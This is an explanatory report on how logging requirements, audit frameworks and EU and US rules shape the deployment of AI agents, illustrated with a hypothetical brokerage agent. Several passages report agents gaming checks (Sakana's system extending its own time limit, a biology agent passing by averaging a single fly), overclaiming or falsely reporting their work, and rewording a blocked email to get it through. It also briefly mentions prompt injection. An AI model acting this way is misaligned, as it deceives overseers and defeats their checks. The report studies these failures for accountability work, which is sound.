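# How Logging Requirements Shape Where and How AI Agents Are Deployed

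## What is a record of an AI agent's work, and who wants one?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a browser, a database or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent sends the email or edits the file itself, often after a long series of steps that nobody watches. A record of its work is anything left afterwards that someone can use to find out what those steps were. The simplest kind is a log, which is a stored, time-stamped list of events from one run. A run is one task, from first instruction to last action. Many logs have too little detail for anyone to answer a serious question with them, or are too easy to alter. A *reconstructable record* is a log detailed and trustworthy enough for an outsider to establish what happened, under whose authority, and whether the agent or the people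 around it broke any rules.

Where an agent runs strongly affects who can make such a record and who keeps it. Knowing how an agent's parts fit together helps explain why.

### How an agent works

An AI agent combines a language model with what *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls an action layer. The model interprets the user's goal and turns it into a plan, and the action layer carries out the plan using tools, memory and outside services. A program called the agent's loop, or harness, passes messages between the two.

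*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The loop first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The model cannot carry out the call itself, so the loop does, then adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

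Codex sends the model the whole conversation with every query. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation grows too long, the loop replaces it with a shorter substitute. The model then no longer receives the full history of the run, and anyone who wants that history must have stored it separately. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of a service for running agents on Claude models, therefore treats the log as a separate component, outside both the loop and the model's working text.

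A tool call usually has to pass a permission check before it runs. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings that a customer of Claude Managed Agents can choose for a tool: run every call automatically, wait for a person every time, or have the server assess each call and then run it, deny it or pause for a person. If a call is denied, the agent receives an error message instead of a result, and the run continues. The service records the outcome of the check in the event for that call, usually with the setting that produced it.

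The events listed in Anthropic's *Reference* for the service include the user's messages, tool calls and their results, human approvals, errors, and the start and end of each query to the model. The event for the model's thinking is designed to mark only that thinking is under way and contains none of the text. Other systems may store much less. OpenTelemetry is the common open standard for telemetry, the data that software sends out about its own activity. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which are still in development, make the text of messages opt-in. A log that follows these conventions could therefore record that an agent queried a model forty times without including the text of any message.

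### A run at a brokerage

A hypothetical brokerage gives its advisers an AI agent. A client writes to ask why her portfolio lost value last quarter and why the firm charged her a $60 fee. Her adviser forwards the message to the agent and tells it to deal with the request.

The agent opens the client's file and then her brother's, because the two share a family trust. One fund accounts for most of the loss, so the agent requests an order to sell it. The firm does not let agents trade, so the permission check blocks the request. The agent then requests a refund of the fee. Refunds need a person's approval, so the run pauses until the adviser glances at the amount and clicks to approve. Finally, the agent emails the client, which the firm's settings allow without approval. The email explains the loss well, but it also gives the balance of her brother's personal account, which she had no right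 to know.

With a good log, an investigator could establish that the agent had read both files, that the adviser had approved the refund and nothing else, and that nobody saw the email before it went out. Without one, the investigator would have only the email and the adviser's memory. Even with a good log, the investigator might not be able to explain why the agent included the balance.

Only the loop handled every step, so the other systems involved could not fill the gap. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and answers for its use. It generally has access to everything the agent outputs (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, *Visibility into AI Agents*, 2024), while the provider of a tool sees only the part that concerns its own service. The brokerage's mail server has a copy of the email, and its client database may have a trace of two lookups. The trading system has nothing,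 because the permission check stopped the order before it got there.

### Where the model, the loop and the record sit

A firm that deploys an agent decides separately where the model runs, where the loop and tools run, and where the record is stored, though people speak of a "hosted" agent as if these were one decision. *Hosted execution* means running the loop and tools on servers that a model company or cloud company operates. *Local execution* means running them on the user's or customer's own machines, even if the loop calls a model over the internet. Neither term specifies *custody*, which is who stores the record and can read, change, withhold or delete it.

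An agent's tools can run in one place while the record of its work is kept in another. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) reports that since May 2026 customers of Claude Managed Agents have been able to run the tools on their own machines, while the agent loop and the history stay at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* says that tool inputs and outputs still go to the company because the model needs the results to choose its next step. A brokerage with this set-up could truthfully tell its clients that the agent opens their files on the firm's own servers, but the log, including whatever the agent had read in those files, would be at Anthropic.

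The brokerage's agent could run in any of four basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | Model | Loop and tools | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the model company | Model company | Model company | Model company; the brokerage can fetch it |
| Customer's cloud account | Model company or a cloud company | Servers the brokerage rents | The brokerage's own database |
| Laptop with a remote model | Model company | The adviser's laptop | The laptop, unless the firm collects it |
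| Customer's own hardware | The brokerage | The brokerage | The brokerage |

The brokerage has the least to build when everything is at the model company. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the service keeps the event history and customers can fetch all of it. But the service does not qualify for zero data retention, an arrangement under which the model company does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers. What the agent read about the client and her brother stays in the transcript until the brokerage deletes it.

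In November 2026 Anthropic opened a private beta for customers who want the loop and the log in their own cloud account or data centre. According to Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), the customer runs the server, the database and the machines on which the tools work, and only the model stays outside. Vonk's *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (2026), which is based on the documentation rather than a trial of the software, notes that every prompt and tool result still travels to the model's provider, so the contents of both client files still leave the brokerage. Vonk also found a default setting that matters for evidence. If a safety filter declines a request sent to Anthropic directly, a different Claude model may answer it, and the customer can discover the switch only by reading the session history. The brokerage might therefore need its log to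 learn which model wrote the email. When the beta runs in a rented cloud account, it still counts as hosted execution because a cloud company operates the machines, but the brokerage has custody of the record.

When an agent runs on a laptop, the loop and tools act on the adviser's own files while the model runs remotely. Codex works this way, and so can Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for which Anthropic documents allow, ask and deny rules much like those of the hosted service. OpenAI had Codex resend the full conversation with each query partly to support customers with zero data retention. For those customers, a full record of the run could survive only on the laptop, and it would be lost if the adviser wiped the machine. Part of the record is unreadable even there because, as Bolin explains, the model's reasoning comes back as a short summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's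 servers can decrypt.

The brokerage could also keep everything in the building. Users can change the address where Codex sends its queries, and the loop can use any model behind a compatible interface, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes. A firm with a suitable machine could install a downloadable model and send no prompts to anyone. Only the firm would then have the evidence about its own mistake, and the client's brother would have to trust the firm that the log was complete.

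### Who wants the record

Engineers want a record of an agent's work so that they can fix problems. Anthropic first put each agent's loop, log and tools into a single container, a sealed-off software environment. When a run got stuck, its engineers could watch only a stream of events in which a bug in the loop, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To learn more, they had to open a command line inside the container, which often held user data, so in effect they could not debug it. They lacked observability, the ability to follow a system's behaviour from the data it produces. Anthropic later moved the log outside the container, which also allowed a new loop to read the log after a crash and resume from the last event. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) states that a whole run "can be reconstructed from its session at any point", and offers this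 as a reason to buy the hosted service. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it applies better to the steps of a run than to the reasons for them, because the stored events omit the model's thinking.

Security teams start by suspecting that somebody interfered. At the brokerage, they would want to know whether a client file contained planted text telling the agent to reveal the balance, an attack called prompt injection. The stored result of the file read could show this, unlike the email. Security teams also want to see agent activity alongside everything else they monitor. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Managed Agents exports its log over OpenTelemetry for this purpose.

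Regulators and courts want the record as proof, and some laws already require firms to keep it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) treats AI agents as a new case of an old problem in economics and law: whoever delegates a task knows less about the work than whoever performs it, and needs a way to find out whether the performer stayed within its authority. Chan and colleagues compare records of agents' activity to financial audits and government records of decisions, and argue that enforcers will need ways to trace harm back to the people responsible. Kolt is less hopeful about monitoring, because an agent may act too fast, at too large a scale and for reasons too opaque for the usual methods to work.

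The record also matters to people who might be blamed. Passi and Singh warn that users of agents can become "moral crumple zones", held responsible for failures that others shaped. The adviser approved only a $60 refund, but if the log showed an approval shortly before the email and left out what it covered, she would seem to have approved much more. The client and her brother may have a dispute with the brokerage, which holds most of the evidence, and the brokerage may be in the same position with the model company. Passi and Singh therefore recommend that organisations deploying agents insist on access to incident records and on independent review.

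Safety researchers instead look for signs that an agent pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 case in which the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In their own fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory, a coding agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly to represent the whole group and passed because its result happened to fall within the permitted margin. The scientists noticed only when they reviewed its steps. One task in one laboratory can't show how common this is, but it does show that a correct result is poor evidence of a sound procedure.

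Someone still has to read the record, and it can be long. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log came to 7,230 words.

These readers want different things from a log. An engineer may need it for a week, and a court may want it years later in its original state. A researcher would like thousands of runs from many different firms. The client's brother might prefer that his balance had not been recorded at all. It is an open question whether such demands change where firms put the model, the loop and tools, and the record, and how any change affects control, privacy and safety. A company that runs the whole agent is well placed to record all of it, which might favour hosting. But Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, which recommends the hosted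 service to most firms because it is simpler to operate, gives compliance as one reason to keep an agent on the customer's own infrastructure.

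## What must a record contain for a run to be reconstructed?

Suppose the client's brother complains, and the brokerage asks an investigator to find out how his balance reached his sister's inbox. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the investigator would need and distinguishes three terms. *Accountability* is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the system followed the rules and who was responsible if it did not. A system has *auditability* if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. *Auditing* is reconstructing events from the evidence. The paper's main claim is that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable.

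### Five conditions for a verdict

In this framework, an audit produces a five-part verdict: the action, the context in which the agent took it, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part depends on a condition the system must meet, and Nian and colleagues propose two measures for each condition.

| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
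|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of rule-relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record covers; amount of the run that falls in the gaps |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
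| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who started them; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Level of protection, from none to signed; time needed to verify the whole record |

The measures come in pairs because a log can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a log might record that each database query happened but not what the agent asked for or what came back. That log covers every action, but an auditor could reconstruct almost nothing from it. A log that covers nine-tenths of a run's phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

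A system counts as auditable if it meets chosen thresholds on seven of these measures. The other three (delay, average chain length and verification time) only describe how easy an audit would be. Nian and colleagues don't say where to set the thresholds, and they argue only informally that five conditions are enough. They treat privacy as a limit on how a firm may collect evidence, not as a sixth condition.

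### One run in six events

A log of the brokerage's run might look like this.

| Event | Time | Action | Outcome | Person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Adviser forwards the client's message | Run starts | – |
| 2 | 10:02:19 | Read client's file | Done | Not requested |
| 3 | 10:02:24 | Read brother's file | Done | Not requested |
| 4 | 10:03:05 | Order sale of fund | Blocked | – |
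| 5 | 10:03:20 | Refund $60 fee | Done | Adviser, 10:04:02 |
| 6 | 10:04:31 | Email client | Done | Not requested |

Say the firm's compliance manual has three rules for agents:

1. An agent may not request a trade.
2. An agent may pay a refund only after a person approves it.
3. Once an agent has opened another client's file, a person must approve any email it sends.

The email went out because nobody built the third rule into the permission settings. All three rules are what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which a program can check against the log without interpreting any text. With the full log, the program would find that the agent broke the first rule at event 4, kept the second at event 5 and broke the third at event 6.

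Without the approval column, the log still lists all six events, and the first rule is still easy to check. But the log no longer shows whether a person approved the refund before the money went out. The program therefore cannot return "complied" or "violated" for the second and third rules, which the framework classes as "undecidable". The share of decidable rules falls from three out of three to one out of three. The adviser also loses her proof that she approved only the refund.

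Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition. If a rule depends on a field that is missing from every recorded step relevant to that rule, nobody can decide from the record whether the rule was followed. The proof is short, because deciding a rule requires all of its fields. Even a million events without an approval field would leave every rule about approvals undecidable. They call this "not a deep result", but it matters in practice because whoever designs the log's format also determines which rules anyone can check later.

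If we restore the column but delete event 4, the blocked order, the record shows only that the agent read two files, refunded a fee and explained a loss. The program checks the first rule and wrongly returns "complied". In this respect a missing event is worse than a missing field, which at least produces a visible "undecidable". No other system could correct the mistake, because the order never reached the trading system.

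In a similar example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent changes the content, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the second attempt cannot tell whether the agent simply sent an approved email or reworded a blocked one to get it through. Their coverage measure does not fully solve this problem, because it cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded. They suggest that systems may need to mark the start and end of each phase, but leave the question open.

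The example also shows how little a structural rule can express. The third rule would flag a harmless email as readily as the one that revealed the balance. Whether an email discloses something private depends on what it says, and the framework does not yet cover rules about content.

### Debugging logs and audit evidence

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a log designed for finding faults can be complete for that purpose but lack the information needed to settle a dispute. The log may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient, whether the message included private data, or who can retract it.

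Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, builds a design around this difference. Developers write ordinary log entries where they think they will be useful, in whatever form suits them. Audit evidence, in Tallam's sense, has one fixed format, and the system produces a record for every decision whether or not a developer thought of it. Each record contains:

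- the full chain of people and agents whose authority the action relied on
- the decision, including any change to the request or referral to a person
- the policy clauses behind the decision
- confirmation from each enforcing system that it carried the decision out
- identifiers that link the record to related ones
- a cryptographic seal

For the $60 refund, the record would name the adviser as well as the agent, cite the refund rule, and confirm that the system had enforced the pause for approval. The linking identifiers matter most when some records are lost or belong to another company. An auditor could use them to see from any one record which others should exist, and so could tell when a record was missing rather than assume that nothing had happened.

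Tallam also requires that incomplete records still limit the set of actions the agent could have taken, and that this set shrink as more records are found. In a test on 1,000 synthetic workflows, the reconstruction never left out an action that the workflow had taken, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system with live agents.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also advises developers to log an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. That might help the brokerage learn why the agent included the balance. But a firm cannot log reasoning that the model company withholds, and Anthropic's hosted service withholds the text of the model's thinking.

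Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. After reviewing 89 sources, they concluded that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three.

### Protection against changes and losses

The investigator also has to know whether anyone altered the log after the complaint. Nian and colleagues define four levels of integrity:

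- **None (level 0).** Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Append-only (level 1).** The system does not let anyone delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography protects their contents.
- **Hash-chained (level 2).** Each entry carries a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so a change to one breaks the links that follow.
- **Signed (level 3).** Digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

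A firm cannot add this protection retrospectively. If the brokerage signs its log on the day the complaint arrives, the signature shows that nobody has changed the log since then, but someone could have edited it before.

A log can also pass verification with entries missing. If a crash destroys the newest entries in a hash chain, the remaining links still verify. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested how often this happens in a system that decides whether each tool call may run. The system writes each decision to a hash chain before answering the agent, and gives no decision if it cannot write. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off parts of the system in 13 ways and compared 155,946 requests with the chain. The chain contained every decision that a client had received.

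Shaw then switched the database to a setting that confirms an entry before saving it to disk. Over five runs, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received. Every chain still passed verification, so an auditor who relied on the chain alone would have missed the loss.

The tests also produced 4,548 cases in which the system recorded a decision but answered after the standard client software's two-second timeout. With strict settings, that software would already have refused the tool call. An entry that reads "allowed" therefore does not prove that the action took place, so the brokerage's log needs to include the outcome as well as the decision.

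### Current gaps and the cost of closing them

Nian and colleagues support their position with three kinds of evidence, all from tools that they or their co-authors built. The first is a scan of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the scanner, which checks a project's code and settings without running the agent. It looks for weaknesses such as exposed passwords, excessive permissions, or tools that pass unchecked input to a dangerous operation. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 critical. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

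The scan looked for security flaws and did not measure the quality of any project's logs. Nian and colleagues reason that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a project could have secure code and log nothing. The count may also include many false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on a set with 42 known vulnerabilities, it found 40 and raised six false alarms. But when a later version examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad privileges. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a different auditing method, reports that Agent Audit found no validated vulnerabilities in another project, Langflow. The 617 findings suggest that public agent code is often carelessly written, but they are weak evidence about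 record-keeping.

The second kind of evidence is about delay. A program called Aegis scans each tool call, checks whether it is permitted, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the result. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

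This is good evidence that checking and recording each action need not slow an agent down. It does not show that the record would survive a crash, and Aegis captures the immediate caller better than the chain of people and agents behind it. In Shaw's stricter design, writing a durable record took about 45% of the server's time on each decision, and one customer organisation could make about 58 decisions a second on a laptop before delays became long. That is more than enough for one adviser, but a firm with thousands of busy agents might reach the limit.

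The third kind of evidence concerns what an investigator can recover without a log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that write a text together. Each agent has a secret key that slightly biases its choice of words. An auditor with all the keys can later slide a window along the text, score each stretch against each key, and mark where one agent's writing ends and another's begins. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent.

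Identifying which agent caused a failure was much harder. When the transcript kept the agents' names, the method identified the responsible agent in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on the procedure. Without names, it was right in 22% to 24% of cases, compared with at most 4% for the same procedures without the hidden signal. Even with the signal, an investigator working without names would blame the wrong agent more than three times out of four. The method also needs honest agents that took part from the start, and it works on text, not tool calls. It could not recover the brokerage's approval or its blocked order.

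Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully audited any deployed system and that they examined no commercial products. Their evidence is stronger for the separate parts of an audit than for a complete one.

### Why running the agent again does not fill the gap

With ordinary software, an investigator who has the same program and inputs can often run it again and get the same result. This is less reliable with an agent, because the model chooses its words partly at random. On a hosted service, output can vary even with the randomness switched off. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, attributes this to tiny rounding differences that depend on how many requests the server processes together. The model may also have changed. A paper on the recording tool *NovaFabric* (October 2026) calls re-running a prompt a month later "a new experiment". The client's portfolio will have moved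 by then, and her brother may have a different balance. A full re-run with live tools could also refund another $60 and send another email.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how much repeated runs differ on two invented financial tasks. In one task, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, handled each of 50 data problems three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. One case involved a trade with a negative price. The agent decided to quarantine the data every time, but it called the tool for alerting a person only in the first run. An investigator who re-ran that case could reproduce the decision and still be wrong about whether the agent had originally tried to alert anyone.

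Replay tools therefore usually play back stored results. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every point where a run depends on something unpredictable, such as a model's answer or a tool's result, and supplies the stored version during the replay. In tests on six recorded failures with simulated models, the replay came out identical 20 times in a row without querying a model. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), guaranteeing an identical replay requires the same code and settings, software that behaves predictably between the recorded points, and a record of every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. The replay must also check that each stored result matches the request.

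Re-running the model itself is more promising when a firm controls it. An earlier *NovaFabric* paper (September 2026) specifies the same model weights, software, data and environment for an exact re-run, and says the results may still differ. Shah observed that a local model replays exactly if it handles one request at a time and starts from a fixed random seed. Local execution with a local model can produce better evidence in this respect than a hosted service, because the service's customers normally cannot keep a copy of the model.

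Even an inexact re-run can help show how likely a failure was. Shah's method keeps the early steps of a run as they were, repeats the rest many times with simulated tools, and counts how often the failure recurs. The brokerage could use this method to estimate how often its agent reveals the balance after opening the brother's file, but would still need the log to establish what the agent did that morning.

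### The agent's own account

Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that if the adviser asked the agent what it did, the reply would be worth very little in a dispute, where the first question is who authorised the transaction and within what limits. Neely prefers a record like one from a product demonstration. In the demonstration, an agent was allowed to make refunds under $25, a control outside the model stopped a $40 request, and the record showed the limit being enforced.

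There is now good evidence that agents' reports are unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents based on twelve models by asking them to review sets of files and comparing their final reports with transcripts of their tool calls. The test was lenient, since an agent got credit for a file if it had seen one line that appeared nowhere else. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either falsely claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

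Those were set tasks, but the problem also appears in everyday use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of cases where users challenged an agent and it admitted the problem, the most common fault was overstated success. One agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every command meant to create them.

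Both teams could identify false claims because they could check them against a record of the run. That record should still include the agent's report, as evidence of what the adviser was told and might have relied on.

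## Which rules require records of what agents do?

The European Union's AI law requires logging, but the requirement does not apply yet and will cover only some agents. In the United States, record-keeping rules for finance already apply, but regulators wrote them with letters, orders and emails in mind. Several other bodies have published voluntary guidance on keeping records of what agents do.

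### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or pays someone else to, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The logging duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider follow its performance after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

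Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same, according to the texts in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial firms store these logs with the documents that EU financial law already makes them keep.

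The six-month minimum can run out before a dispute begins. Suppose an agent screens out a job applicant in January, and she learns in September that it misread her qualifications. A firm that kept the log only for the legal minimum might have deleted it in July. She could argue that a longer period was appropriate for a recruitment system, but the Act doesn't specify one.

Article 12 also leaves the contents of most logs open. It lists required entries only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For any other high-risk system, the provider must work out which events are relevant. No list includes an approval field, although Nian and colleagues showed that nobody can check a rule about approvals without one.

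*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share work, the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors would not satisfy Article 12. The paper attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what, or to oversight that a person never really exercised. In the brokerage example, the log shows that the adviser approved the refund, but not whether she saw anything besides the amount. The point about failures is persuasive, but the legal conclusion is less certain because Article 12 refers to monitoring "the operation" of a system and does not expressly mention the conduct of the people around it.

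### Which agents count as high-risk

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose rather than on how independently it acts. The Act lists sensitive uses, which the law firm Cooley summarises as including employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants or decides who can have a loan would normally be covered. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, but only if an outside body has to assess the product before sale.

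Most everyday office work falls outside both categories. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can run commands, nor is an agent that explains investment losses to clients. The brokerage's agent could therefore email the brother's balance to his sister without being subject to Article 12.

Some systems on the sensitive list can also fall outside the high-risk class, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The provider decides this itself but must still register the system in an EU database. Cooley notes that the Commission proposed dropping this registration duty in November 2025 and that lawmakers refused.

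General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify such a system partly by how its provider describes it. If the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting job applications. A provider that sells one agent for all office work would therefore have to exclude recruitment and credit decisions throughout its materials or meet the high-risk requirements, including logging.

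A firm also could not avoid the rules by dividing a task among several agents. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft extends high-risk status to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A deployer can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. If the brokerage used its client-service agent for job applications, it could take on a provider's duties for software it did not write.

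These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### Logs "under their control"

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the result as a shared obligation. In practice, whoever controls the logs must keep them, and who controls them depends on how a firm has set up its agent.

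Suppose the brokerage buys a recruitment agent. If the vendor runs it and stores the log, the vendor must keep that log for at least six months. If the agent runs on the brokerage's computers and sends no log back, the vendor has nothing to keep, and the brokerage must keep the log instead. If the brokerage builds the agent around a model it accesses over the internet, the brokerage is probably both provider and deployer. In that case, the model company has supplied only a component, and the brokerage must keep the whole record.

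Possessing a log is not quite the same as controlling it, though, and it can be hard to tell who has control. When a hosted service stores a log that the customer can download and delete, both firms could plausibly control it, and both would then have to keep it. In other cases, perhaps neither party has control. A Codex user has the encrypted block of the model's reasoning but cannot read it, while OpenAI can read it but may not have kept a copy. It is unclear who controls such a block, if it counts as a log at all.

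The qualification gives firms reasons both for and against having the provider host the agent. A provider might prefer to host because it must monitor its product after sale, and having its own log would make that easier. The log would also give it evidence if a customer blamed the product for a mistake. But a provider that ships software to customers' machines avoids the cost of storing their logs and the awkwardness of holding their clients' personal data. A deployer might choose a hosted agent to avoid storing the logs itself, or a local one to keep the evidence from anyone else.

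Companies that avoid holding logs still have other duties. A provider must build a system that can log, wherever it runs. A deployer must monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents, all of which is difficult without a log. These duties limit the incentive to hold no records, which is strongest for a vendor whose customers can do the logging themselves.

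EU lawmakers also tied responsibility to control in 2026, when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without consent. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests that providers who keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could be expected to follow up reports of misuse. For other providers, corrective measures should take account of how they released the system, for example as open source. The ban is separate from the logging articles, but it also places greater expectations on a firm that runs the system itself.

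The regulator asking for the logs may differ too. Under the same regulation, the EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would generally include a model company's own agents. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Office's powers include compelling firms to produce information and fining them up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing breaches. National authorities keep primary responsibility in some areas, including financial institutions.

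### Later dates and an unfinished standard

The EU AI Act's logging articles were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set a date of 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Cooley's overview of the changes mentions new dates for high-risk systems but no change to what their logs must contain. Machinery now falls largely outside the high-risk rules and will come under its own safety law.

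A provider that lawfully sold a system before the relevant date can also keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This exemption might not last long for agents, because their developers often replace the underlying model or add tools. How soon some agents need compliant logs could depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

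Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on late technical standards. Article 12 sets a goal, and a standard is supposed to turn it into requirements that engineers can test. The draft standard for logging, *prEN 18229-1* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. That would leave providers about six months before the first deadline.

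The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An authority or the provider must be able to use that account to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Such an account is narrower than a reconstructable record. An investigator could learn from it that a recruitment agent worked as its provider intended and still not know who had told the agent to reject people without a degree.

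The draft is stricter than the Act in two ways, though. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, which could cover an order that a permission check blocked. And if a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must plan for logs to last until people can identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take much longer than six months.

CEN's draft relies on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical detail. The German engineering association VDE described an earlier version of ISO/IEC 24970 in *EU AI Act* (2025). That version called for logging during normal operation, during automated checks and during human intervention, and for details of errors, retries and recovery steps. Developers could put the logging component in software or hardware and choose their own format. VDE mentions no requirement to keep the component in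 a particular place.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international draft had reached its final stage and that neither standard was finished. To save time, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC (2025), decided that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if the comment round went well. Any comments would then wait for the next edition. Even a published standard would not immediately protect the firms that follow it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that regulators presume systems built to a standard comply only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

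### What US financial regulators have said

FINRA, an industry body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), writes and enforces rules for American brokerages. FINRA's *GenAI*, the generative AI chapter of its 2026 annual oversight report, has a new passage about agents. It warns that agents may exceed their authority and that long chains of steps can make results hard to trace. It says firms "may wish to consider" how to track agents' actions and decisions, how to monitor their access to data, and where a person should review their work.

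The chapter recommends ongoing monitoring of prompts and outputs, which "may include storing prompt and output logs" and noting which model version was in use. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, describes six types of agent that firms are exploring, including some that execute trades. The post ends with a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones.

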